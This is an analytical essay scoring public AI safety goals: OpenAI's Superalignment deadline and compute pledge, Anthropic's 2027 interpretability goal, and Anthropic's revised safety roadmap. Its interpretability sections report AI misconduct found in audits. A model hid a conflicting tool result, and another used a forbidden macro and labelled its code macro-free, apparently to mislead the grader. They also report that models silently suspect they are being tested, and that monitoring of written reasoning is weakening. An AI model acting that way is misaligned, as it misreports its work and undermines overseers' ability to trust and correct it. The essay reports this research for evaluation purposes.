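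OpenAI's account of who would get the compute has changed the most. Its announcement assigned the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin that it was "not necessarily for this particular team". In the summer of 2024, five senators asked Sam Altman, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on "research on AI safety", a broader category than superintelligence alignment. OpenAI answered that it would keep the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV.

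Safety efforts across a whole company can include work on current models, such as stopping a chatbot from helping with crimes. In 2023 OpenAI had described such work as separate from the new team's. If work on current models now counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the pledge without spending anything extra on superintelligence. Nobody outside the company can check, because neither the letter as Bloomberg reported it nor Altman's post included a figure for what OpenAI had spent.

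### Four possible verdicts

In December 2026 someone could argue that the four-year goal is still pending, that it failed in 2024, that it was never a forecast, or that it is void.

The goal is arguably still "pending" because its deadline is seven months away. OpenAI made the claim in its own name, called the team only its "chief basic research bet", and still exists. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* uses this reading, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. In June 2026, its forecasters put the chance of such an announcement at 1%.

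Anyone who takes this view also has to accept that the dates of Leike's checkpoints have passed. By July 2025 the remaining work should have been mostly engineering. More than a year later, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the field has no satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise what they learn, and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. That is an unsolved research problem, and one that the 2023 team had set out to study. The July 2026 checkpoint is harder to judge because Leike made it depend on capabilities. Pachocki describes models that already carry out research projects, but Fortune reported in the same month that OpenAI's researchers still handed very little high-level planning to them. The automated alignment researcher is late if the models were capable enough by July 2026; otherwise, Leike's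 extension applies.

The argument for judging the goal "failed" is that the people who were supposed to reach it stopped trying in May 2024. Some forecasters had decided in advance to count this as failure. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, the question *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* would resolve to "no" if the team dissolved before Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, believed that it had succeeded. The question resolved to "no" on 20 May 2024. Another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, had resolved to "no" three days earlier, though it had been due to run until 2027.

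These questions are well made because their rules were set in advance. But the question writers chose those rules, and OpenAI never agreed to them. If another group at OpenAI had made a great breakthrough in 2025, the second question would still have resolved "no". The two Manifold questions are about the team and the Metaculus question is about the company, so all three answers can be correct.

The third view is that there is nothing to score because OpenAI announced a goal, not a forecast. OpenAI gave no probability of succeeding within four years, so the announcement can't be given a Brier score. But it did set a deadline, and if the problem is still unsolved in July 2027, OpenAI will have missed its goal without having made a bad forecast. When Filan asked what would happen if the team fell short even though AI had advanced as expected, Leike said it would have to tell the public, because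 "we are accountable to that goal".

The remaining verdict, "void", is the most lenient. OpenAI announced the goal and the compute together, and Leike told Filan that the whole strategy was to turn compute into alignment. If the compute never came, nobody tried the plan, so it did not fail. But OpenAI never made the goal explicitly conditional on the compute, and it was responsible for providing that compute. Whether those facts should count against a verdict of "void" is a general question about conditional claims.

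### The arithmetic of a conditional claim

Suppose that a research leader says, "If we get the resources, we have a 60% chance of success," and that the chance of getting them is 50%. The chance of getting the resources and then succeeding is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. There may also be some chance of succeeding without them. In full, the chance of success is

> (chance that the condition holds × chance of success if it holds) + (chance that it fails × chance of success anyway).

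If the team would have a 10% chance without the resources, the second part adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, for a total of 35%.

The leader has made three forecasts, giving a 50% chance that the resources arrive, a 60% chance of success if they arrive, and a 35% chance of success overall. If the resources never arrive and the project fails, the resource forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the overall forecast gets 0.12. The 60% forecast gets no score because its condition was never met. If the resources do arrive and the project still fails, the 60% forecast scores 0.36.

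Someone could therefore give OpenAI's project low overall odds and still be fairly hopeful about the research. A forecaster who put its chance of success at 15%, the play-money market's figure, might have thought it had a 30% chance with the promised compute, a 50% chance of getting that compute, and no chance without it. The same 15% could also come from someone who was sure the compute would come but thought little of the plan.

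Forecasting sites handle this by asking the conditional question separately. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had fired Altman and it was unclear who would run the company. Metaculus' *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027?* (2023) asked how likely OpenAI was to reach the goal if Altman became the next permanent chief executive, and how likely if he did not. Altman got the job back, so only the first probability can be compared with what happened.

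### When the claimant controls the condition

A scorer can fairly leave the 60% unscored if the resources depended on somebody else. If a university group's government grant falls through, for example, neither the group nor anyone judging it learns anything about its idea. If the group also forecast that it would get the grant, the scorer can mark that forecast separately.

Judging a conditional forecast only when its condition is met is much less fair if the claimant decides whether it is met. Suppose a company starts ten projects and says that each has a 60% chance of success if fully funded. After a year it stops funding the five that are going worst, and three of the other five succeed. The company can now say that three out of five fully funded projects succeeded, exactly as it forecast, but only three of the ten projects it announced did, which is 30%. This can happen without any dishonesty,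 because companies normally cut projects that disappoint them.

Clinical trials have the same problem with patients who stop taking their medicine. Suppose 100 patients get a new drug and 100 get a placebo. Forty of those on the drug stop because it makes them feel worse, and only six of them recover. Of the 60 who continue, 30 recover. In the placebo group, 36 recover. If the researchers count only the patients who kept taking the drug, it looks clearly better than the placebo, at 50% against 36%, because those patients were the ones who were doing well. If they count everyone who was supposed to take the drug, the recovery rate is also 36%, so the drug made no difference.

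For this reason, trial researchers usually base their main result on every patient they assigned to a treatment, whether or not the patient took it. They call this the intention-to-treat principle. A doctor can use the result to judge what to expect from prescribing the drug, including side effects. It is less useful to a chemist who wants to know what the drug does in someone who takes it.

Someone deciding how far to trust a company's announcements should count every project it announced, including those it under-resourced, but someone deciding whether a research idea is any good should look only at cases where it was properly tried. A missed goal should therefore count against whoever controlled the condition even if the condition was not met, and against anyone else only if it was.

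By that rule, OpenAI cannot call its goal void. It chose the 20% figure, it owned the chips, and its managers turned down the requests for compute. For the company, not supplying the compute was one way the project could fail, and it was better placed than anyone to know how likely that was.

Leike, by contrast, could ask for compute but not award it, so the project's collapse is weak evidence about his judgment of the research. It is better evidence about his forecast of how much compute the team could get. He told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that the team could get even more than the 20% if it had a good plan for using it, but according to Kahn it could not get close to the original amount. Leike might answer that the plans were not yet good enough, but the forecast looks poor.

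Sutskever falls somewhere in between. Kahn's sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute, and he lost that influence after he voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, but another said it had been bad from the start. If that source is right, Sutskever's vote cannot have been the main cause of the shortage, and the company is more clearly responsible for the failure.

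A scorer should respect Leike's other condition, that AI would become capable enough in time, because it depended on the whole industry and he stated it in 2023, before he could know how things would go.

The Superalignment team's record is not good evidence about how hard alignment is. A sceptic cannot say that four years and a fifth of OpenAI's compute failed to solve the problem, because the team had ten months and, on the available evidence, a small fraction of that compute. Its record also neither confirms nor refutes Leike's 85% estimate.

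### Who inherits the goal

When the team broke up, Leike went to Anthropic, a rival AI company, and Sutskever started a new one, Safe Superintelligence. Neither has taken on the July 2027 deadline, and holding them to it would make little sense because they lost the resources it assumed. Leike's 85% estimate still applies to him, because it was his own opinion about "some version of the plan" and didn't specify a date or who would carry it out. If Anthropic one day aligns a superintelligence with the help of automated researchers, he can fairly claim to have been right.

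OpenAI published the goal in its own name, so it remains responsible for it even if it reorganises the staff. Otherwise, any company could avoid missing a public target by reorganising.

OpenAI's current alignment work also looks much like the old plan. Pachocki lists "building an automated AI researcher, iterating with it on the alignment problem" as the company's first priority, and OpenAI had aimed to build a research intern by September 2026 as a first step towards it. But he sets no deadline for solving alignment. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI treated alignment as a tractable problem for a focused team, whereas Pachocki writes that progress on alignment may not keep ahead of progress in intelligence, and he wants labs to be ready to slow down together.

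He also reports that an important safeguard is weakening. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and its tests show that this is becoming less dependable. He sees progress, and says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but he believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He does not mention the 2023 goal, but his assessment suggests that OpenAI does not expect to reach it by July.

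If OpenAI misses the deadline, it will now be up to the company to keep Leike's promise to tell the public. Traders on a small Manifold market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, gave a 23% chance that OpenAI will admit it missed. The market is open until 2031, and either an uncontested remark by a senior leader or a statement that OpenAI needs a few more years would count. Since hardly anyone on Metaculus expects OpenAI to announce a solution either, forecasters seem to think the deadline will most likely pass without a clear answer from the company.

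## Anthropic's 2027 interpretability goal: what "reliably detect most model problems" could mean

OpenAI's goal became hard to score after the company broke up the team behind it. Anthropic's interpretability team is still working, but its 2027 goal is hard to score because of its wording. A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how they combine. If they succeed, they could look for a flaw such as dishonesty inside a model instead of waiting for it to appear in the model's behavior.

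### A goal, a bet and a warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated the goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He also made a personal bet and gave a warning in the essay, each with its own date.

| Statement | Kind | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic aims to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 | Company goal | Start or end of 2027 |
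| Amodei "would bet strongly" on a reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI" within 5–10 years | Personal forecast | April 2030 to April 2035 |
| AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive "as soon as 2026 or 2027" | Warning | Never, strictly speaking |

The claim that Amodei expected interpretability to be solved by 2027 confuses his bet with Anthropic's goal, which is where the 2027 date comes from. The two may describe different achievements, since only the bet mentions very advanced AI. If they describe the same one, Anthropic was aiming to reach it 20 to 32 months after the essay, while its chief executive would bet only on reaching it in five years or more. The goal would then be ambitious, but it would not contradict the bet.

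Amodei's bet doesn't give a probability. If "strongly" means 80%, a lost bet would get a Brier score of 0.64, and if it means 95%, the score would be 0.90. He also bet on the field "on its current trajectory", so he could say the bet no longer applies if the field loses funding or people.

The warning can't be proved wrong, because it says only what could happen by 2027, but it still affects how much the other two statements matter. Amodei described a race in which interpretability has to mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so Anthropic could meet its goal in December 2027 and still be too late. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain" and called for slower development.

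### The goal word by word

Taken literally, "by 2027" means before the year begins, which leaves Anthropic less than four weeks. Companies also use the phrase to mean at some point during the year, which leaves almost thirteen months. Nothing else in Amodei's essay settles which he meant.

"Reliably" needs two error rates, one for problems the tools miss and one for false alarms, and Amodei gave neither. Suppose auditors check a model for 100 possible problems, of which it has five. A tool that catches 90% of the real problems and raises false alarms on 5% of the other 95 will raise about nine alarms on average, just over half of them false. If the false alarm rate falls to 1%, more than four in five alarms will be real.

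Judging whether a tool detects "most" model problems requires a list of those problems. Amodei came closest to giving one when he described a long-run hope for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules), the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, "and much more". That last phrase leaves the list open. It is also unclear whether to count kinds of problem or single cases. If a model has 80 harmless quirks and 20 ways of deceiving people, a tool that finds only the quirks has detected 80% of its problems when each case is counted separately.

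"Detect" could mean that interpretability finds problems by itself or that it does so together with behavioural tests. Amodei's essay supports both readings. He warned that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deceit, and compared relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which suggests a tool that works alone. But his example of progress was an exercise in which some of the successful teams had used interpretability as part of a wider investigation. The distinction has become more important since then because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this increase in unwritten reasoning as one reason for the team's recent change of priorities.

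### Four readings

The table runs from the most lenient reading to the strictest. Each can go with either date, which makes eight versions of the goal.

| Reading | What has to be true | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Alongside other methods, interpretability has repeatedly helped auditors find or explain most kinds of problem on a list | Go through the published audits and count the kinds for which an interpretability finding held up under another method |
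| Joint audit | Auditors who have interpretability tools and behavioural tests find over half of all problems, and clearly more than auditors with behavioural tests alone | Plant many different flaws in many models, and give the interpretability tools to a random half of the auditors |
| Stand-alone | Interpretability alone finds at least 90% of cases of most kinds of problem, with false alarms on at most 1% of sound models | Mix flawed and sound models, and let the auditors see only the models' insides |
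| Brain scan | The same performance on the most capable models and on flaws that nobody planted | Publish each scan before the model's release, then compare it with the problems that come to light later |

The 90% and 1% are a scorer's choices, and another scorer might prefer 80% and 5%. The brain-scan reading is harder to score because nobody knows how many unplanted flaws a model has. A scorer could estimate this the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by checking how many fish from one catch turn up in a second. If behavioural tests find 30 problems and the scan independently finds 12 of those 30, the scan probably catches about 40% of all problems. The estimate fails if some flaws are hard for both methods to find, and a model that hides its flaws well might have many of those.

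### Looking for planted flaws

In the exercise Amodei described, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong with it. More than one blue team succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Amodei reported no success rate, and a rate from one flawed model would have meant little. The blue teams knew the model had a flaw, so the exercise could not measure false alarms.

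Researchers have since turned this kind of exercise into a test for AI agents. Each agent examines a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that has dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, and wins if it uncovers the one hidden motivation behind them. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

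In May 2026 Anthropic published a new kind of tool for such investigations, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow a close reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

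Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs uncovered the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without them did so less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA agents had no access to the training data that caused the flaw, whereas earlier tools worked by leading the auditor back to that data. This matters because the data behind a real flaw may be very rare, or there may be no particular data to find.

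A fourfold improvement is impressive, but 15% is far from "reliably". If each run were independent, an auditor would need 19 to 24 runs for a 95% chance of at least one right answer, and would then have to pick it out from many more wrong ones. But runs with the same tool on the same model are likely to repeat the same mistakes.

These rates measure the chance of finding one particular flaw, so they don't show whether a method detects most problems. *AuditBench* (2026) is closer to what a scorer needs because it has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Its investigator agent could use different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which work by prompting a model and reading its replies. *AuditBench* came out before the NLA paper, so it doesn't show how well NLAs would have done.

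*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined surprising behaviour that nobody had planted. Agents had to predict how a model's response would change after an edit to its prompt, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to make such tools look bad.

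The joint-audit reading requires a detection rate above one half and a clear gain from interpretability. The best rate so far is 42%, on a single flaw. NLAs brought a clear gain in one test, but the other two studies give little reason to expect one everywhere. The stand-alone reading is further from being met, even if a scorer credits NLAs with every win in the tests with win rates of 12% to 15%.

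### Looking for real ones

Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Companies describe such audits in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. These cases are the best evidence for the assistance reading, because the flaws were real and the researchers checked several findings by other methods.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA explanations suggested that, well before it replied, the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the cause was training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers, and they later found such data.

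In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. A separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this.

Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and labeled its code as macro-free. According to the NLA explanations, it was thinking about how to mislead the grader, though it had written nothing about doing so.

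In the language and calculator cases, people had already noticed the odd behaviour and interpretability helped to explain it, so a scorer who insists on "detect" could reasonably exclude them. The clearest example of detection is the finding that models often suspect they are being tested without saying so. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would do damage while writing code, NLA explanations showed such suspicions 16% of the time, though the model never voiced them. The figure was 26% on a set of standard programming problems and under 1% in real conversations with users.

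That last figure is good evidence that false alarms are rare. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations showed suspicion. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, they would have flagged about 40% of ordinary transcripts. The number of suspicions the NLAs missed is unknown, because nobody can directly observe what a model believes.

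Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA explanations also contain false statements at a substantial rate, such as invented quotations from the text the model was reading. They trust broad themes more than details, and look for claims that recur at several points in a text. The method also takes a lot of computation. At 300 tokens (word fragments) per explanation, covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating three million tokens, so Anthropic can't yet use NLAs to watch everything a model does.

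Whether all this satisfies the assistance reading depends on which problems are counted. Of the four kinds Amodei names, the main case studies cover deception and cognitive weaknesses but not power-seeking or jailbreaks. That is exactly half, and "most" means more than half. A scorer who adds unspoken suspicion of tests, under "much more", gets three out of five and can call the reading met. But it is generous to add a problem to the list because the tool happened to find it.

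### Neurons with one main meaning

In October 2026, the researcher Nick Cammarata argued that the parts of a neural network are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. Many researchers had thought that most neurons, the small units that make up a network, mixed unrelated concepts, and that they would have to separate these concepts before they could study anything else.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each direction as a pole.) About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He included a number because early reviewers felt lost without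 one.

The Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and that he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but the definition of "one main meaning" is a much bigger source of doubt. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata defines it too loosely and that the work does not much change the overall picture.

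Nanda's main objection would hold even if the figures were exactly right. Knowing something about what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because two harmless neurons, say one for pointed objects and one for socks, could become part of a dangerous plan when they fire together. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 47 billion pairs, and larger groups would add more combinations. Most of those pairs surely don't matter, and Cammarata himself wants to study how neurons connect, not just label them. But an auditor would need that study to find a flaw, and most of it hasn't been done yet.

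Cammarata's results don't meet any of the four readings, because he measured how many parts people can describe rather than how many problems they can find. His results do make the two strict readings more plausible in the long term. A scorer also shouldn't treat "90% understood" as "90% of problems detected", because a serious flaw could involve the few neurons that nobody understands.

### What to say when the readings disagree

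Supervaluation, a rule philosophers use for vague words, suits this situation. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man "bald", but there are many cut-offs a competent speaker could accept. Under supervaluation, "he is bald" is true of a man with no hair, because he is bald on every acceptable cut-off, and false of a man with a full head of hair, because he is bald on none. For a man in between, the answer depends on the cut-off, so the statement is neither true nor false.

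Under this rule, a schedule claim is met if it was met on every admissible reading, and failed if it failed on every one. If the result depends on the reading, the scorer reports on which readings the claim was met and on which it failed. A reading is admissible only if it was fair at the time. This excludes reading "most" as a tenth or "reliably" as once, since nobody in April 2025 could have understood the words that way.

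As of early December 2026, the goal has arguably been met on the assistance reading, but not on the joint-audit, stand-alone or brain-scan readings. The brain-scan reading may not count, because Amodei called the brain scan a long-run aspiration and made his bet about very advanced AI separately. Excluding it wouldn't change the overall assessment for now, since the goal is still unmet on two other readings.

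On the early date, those two readings will almost certainly fail on 1 January 2027. If they do, anyone who accepts both dates can no longer find that the goal was met on every reading, however well the research goes in 2027. If that person also counts the assistance reading as met, the goal can't have failed on every reading either. The verdict will then stay split, and the results of 2027 can only change which readings are met.

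Turning the split into a percentage would be a mistake, because the number of readings depends on how finely someone divides the wording. "Met on one reading in four" sounds like a score of 25%, but a scorer could make it 20% by splitting the stand-alone reading into two versions, one with a 90% threshold and one with 95%.

### Does vagueness pay?

The obvious objection is that this rule rewards evasive speakers. A company that promises to find 90% of planted flaws by a certain day can fail outright, but one that promises to "make interpretability much more useful" almost never can, because it will always have succeeded on some reading of those words. If only outright failure counts against a company, every company should make vaguer promises.

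Vague claims also add little to a company's credibility when they come true, so a company that wants people to believe in its research has a good reason to be precise. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong lab would satisfy a lenient reading 95% of the time and a strict one 40% of the time, while a weak lab would manage 80% and 5%. If the observer learns only that the lab satisfied the lenient reading, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 54%. If the observer also learns that it missed the strict one, the chance falls to 42%. If the lab had committed to the strict reading and met it, the chance would have risen to 89%.

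This reply works only if people remember to withhold the credit. A goal such as Anthropic's can attract recruits and goodwill when it is announced. Listeners may have the stricter readings in mind at that point, and few of them will later check which reading came true. The best protection is to ask the speaker to choose a reading before the deadline, and to give little credit to a speaker who refuses.

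Anthropic's goal was vague in April 2025 partly because the company didn't know enough to be more specific. Amodei wrote in the same essay that methods for scanning models were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do. That explanation has been weaker since *AuditBench* gave researchers a list of behaviours and a way to count successes. Anthropic still describes its interpretability goal as explaining models' behaviour and finding problems that are hard to see from outside, without giving a date or an error rate. The company can be more exact, since its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal with a target date, a stated level of confidence and a comparison that would decide whether it was met.

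## Anthropic's safety roadmap: dated goals that were edited in public

Anthropic set no test or error rate for its 2027 interpretability goal, but ten months after announcing it, the company published some goals that are much easier to score. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, first issued in February 2026, lists safety goals with target dates. For some, Anthropic also states in words how confident it is. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old text to a public archive, *Previous goals* (2026). It also keeps a numbered log of changes, which had twelve entries by 19 October 2026.

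Anthropic (2026) calls the roadmap a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline should push departments with other priorities to work together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the goals as public targets against which the company will grade itself, "not hard commitments". They are also partly forecasts, because Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects to meet them on time or early.

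Most of the roadmap covers topics other than alignment, including security (keeping people from stealing or tampering with models), safeguards (stopping users from doing harm with them) and proposals for government policy. But it shows every revision, which few AI safety plans do, so the same goals can be scored against their first and latest versions. Parts of the public text are redacted, though Anthropic's staff and board can read the full version.

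Anthropic maintains the archive itself, so an outside copy of the early dates is useful. Soon after the launch, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* listed several goals with their deadlines. The table below includes three of them, and their dates match the archive.

### Seven goals and what became of them

Two of the seven deliverables came from "moonshots", Anthropic's term for ambitious and possibly unconventional security projects. One was a study of how staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and very few outside connections. The other, "provable inference", would sign a model's outputs so that Anthropic could tell whether an attacker had altered the model. Red-teaming means attacking your own defences to find their weaknesses. Claude's Constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave.

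| Deliverable | First date | Latest date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Same | "Highly confident" | Finished 29 March |
| Choice of moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | Same | "Highly confident" | Done "by April 2nd" |
| Secure-environment study, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September, without physical controls |
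| "Provable inference" prototype | 30 September 2026 | Same | None | Built on time, then renamed "inference verification" |
| Policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | Same | None | Published 10 June, declared met 8 July |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Same | "Moderate confidence" | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| "Upholding Claude's Constitution" | 1 October 2026 | None; retired 19 October | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly completed |

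A scorer can compare these outcomes with each goal's first published version, the version in force on its due date, or Anthropic's conclusion.

| Standard | On time | Late | Missed | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dates and wording | 5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Version in force on the due date | 6 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Anthropic's own verdicts | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These counts give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on wording. A stricter scorer could question four of the five goals counted as on time in the first row. "By April 2nd" could mean 2 April, which would be a day late. Anthropic promised a way of "provably" signing outputs but later dropped the word because it implied too narrow a method. It promised policy proposals for managing AI risks "globally" but wrote them mainly for the US federal government. It also promised red-teaming focused on chemical and biological weapons but reported results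 only for biological ones.

None of these objections turns a success into a clear failure, but they do mean that only the data retention report was on time under every reading. That report is internal, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it was on time.

### 138 days late, or exactly on time

The three standards give the most different results for the timing of the secure-environment study. On 2 April, Anthropic gave itself until 15 May, about six weeks, to finish the first phase, which was to list the components it would need and produce a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September. Its archive gives 30 September as the completion date, so the phase took almost six months and finished 138 days late by the original deadline but on time by the revised one.

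There is a case for judging the whole project against an even earlier baseline. In February, before Anthropic had chosen any projects, it wrote that each one should lead to "a working answer to the key open questions" within six months. Counted from the start of April, when Anthropic chose the projects, the six months ended around the start of October. If what Anthropic had by then counts as a working answer, the project kept to its February schedule, even though its first phase badly overran. The 138-day delay is a fair measure of the first phase, since 15 May was the first date anyone set for it, but not of the whole project.

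The page that Anthropic (2026) published in May also gave a wrong target date at the top of the goal, 15 September, while the log on the same page gave 30 September. Anthropic corrected the date on 29 July and recorded the correction. Anyone who had copied the first date in June would have called the study 15 days late. The archived version of the May goal shows only the correct date, so a reader would not know about the mistake without the log.

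The content of the study changed along with its date. Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and begun putting the controls into use. It had also built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would slow people down, which the first phase did not require. But it did not say that it had finished analyzing costs and timelines, and it had prioritized other work over the physical security controls in the project's description. "Broadly achieved" is a fair summary, but a scorer who records only "completed" omits most of these details.

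### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

"Upholding Claude's Constitution" was the only one of the seven goals directly about alignment, and the only one Anthropic did not declare complete. It had four main parts.

Anthropic met the first goal by keeping its public Constitution up to date. It can also reasonably claim to have met the second, which was to assess its models' behaviour systematically, with interpretability as part of the process. It reports that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. But the original goal also called for interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and including the evidence in a system card does not prove that it did.

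The third part was to check a representative sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution. Anthropic ran the check, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A later re-run also found nothing. The last part was to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are aligned, for example by testing whether its assessments would catch a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic did some of this and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

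By that admission, Anthropic missed the goal as written. The deadline was 1 October and Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, so it still counts as missed. If Anthropic had dropped the goal in August, scorers could reasonably have disagreed about whether to count it as missed or withdrawn.

Leaving out retired goals also raises the success rate. Anthropic graded six goals and judged all six successes, a rate of 100%. Including the seventh, which was retired, lowers the rate to 86%, and judging all seven by their first published dates lowers it to 71%. The Pentagon has to report the cost of its major weapons programmes against the original baseline as well as the current one, which makes it harder to improve the reported results by revising the plan.

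Since October the roadmap has had no dated goal under its alignment heading. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which alignment goals would be most effective, and that it will at least keep publishing the Constitution its models are trained on. The goal that was supposed to lead to alignment audits is gone, but Anthropic still says on the same page that it expects to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

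### Testing the reasons for each change

Anthropic promised to "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", but left itself free to change them when its understanding of the risks changed. It gave reasons for the changes it made, so readers can judge whether those changes were consistent with the promise.

Anthropic delayed the secure-environment study to move people and resources to a broad programme of security improvements due in July 2027, which it expected to make the company safer than keeping to the original order would. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. These are good reasons if they are true, and neither is an admission that the team was unable to do the work. But an organisation with limited staff can describe almost any delay as a change of priorities, because a team that is too small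 for two projects and finishes one can accurately say either that it could not do both or that it chose the more important one.

The best available check on the May explanation is whether the favoured project benefits. Its date has not moved since February, and in October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security. If Anthropic finishes the project on time, the explanation will look more credible. The doubts about isolated networks already look less convincing, because by October the company was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

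In July, Anthropic also changed its deadline for updating the public Constitution, and the change was bigger than it looks. The deadline had been 90 days after "relevant internal updates". It is now 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new version. Suppose the company revises the Constitution on 1 January and first deploys a model trained on it on 1 April. The public version would have been due on 1 April under the old wording, but is due on 30 June under the new one. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new rule is sensible, since nobody needs to read a draft that never shaped a model, but it is also more lenient than the old one.

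Renaming "provable inference" is easier to reconcile with the promise. The original purpose was to verify that outputs come from the intended model, and Anthropic decided there were several ways to do this. It built a prototype that works on its live systems and began signing all its internal model traffic, which caught one harmless glitch. The new name also lowers the standard if the method gives less assurance than a proof would, but Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell.

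The retired alignment goal fits the promise least well. Anthropic stopped its routine checks of training data because they were finding nothing new, which is the sort of learning the promise allows for. But it gave no reason for doing less red-teaming than it had intended. Perhaps the work was less useful than expected, or perhaps the team ran out of time, which would be the kind of retreat Anthropic said it would try to avoid. We can't tell from the log which it was.

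Some of the goals are also hard to fail because Anthropic can meet them by declining to act and saying so. After the data retention report, it had six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it would not. It announced that it would not, which met the commitment. One of its two newest policy goals, due on 15 January 2027, is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided against one. A promise to explain a decision is useful, but a scorer should give it less weight than a promise to deliver something.

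### Who decides that a goal is complete

Governance researchers Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". The company sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They still think the roadmap makes it easier to see whether Anthropic's plans are realistic, and they hope other companies will publish their own.

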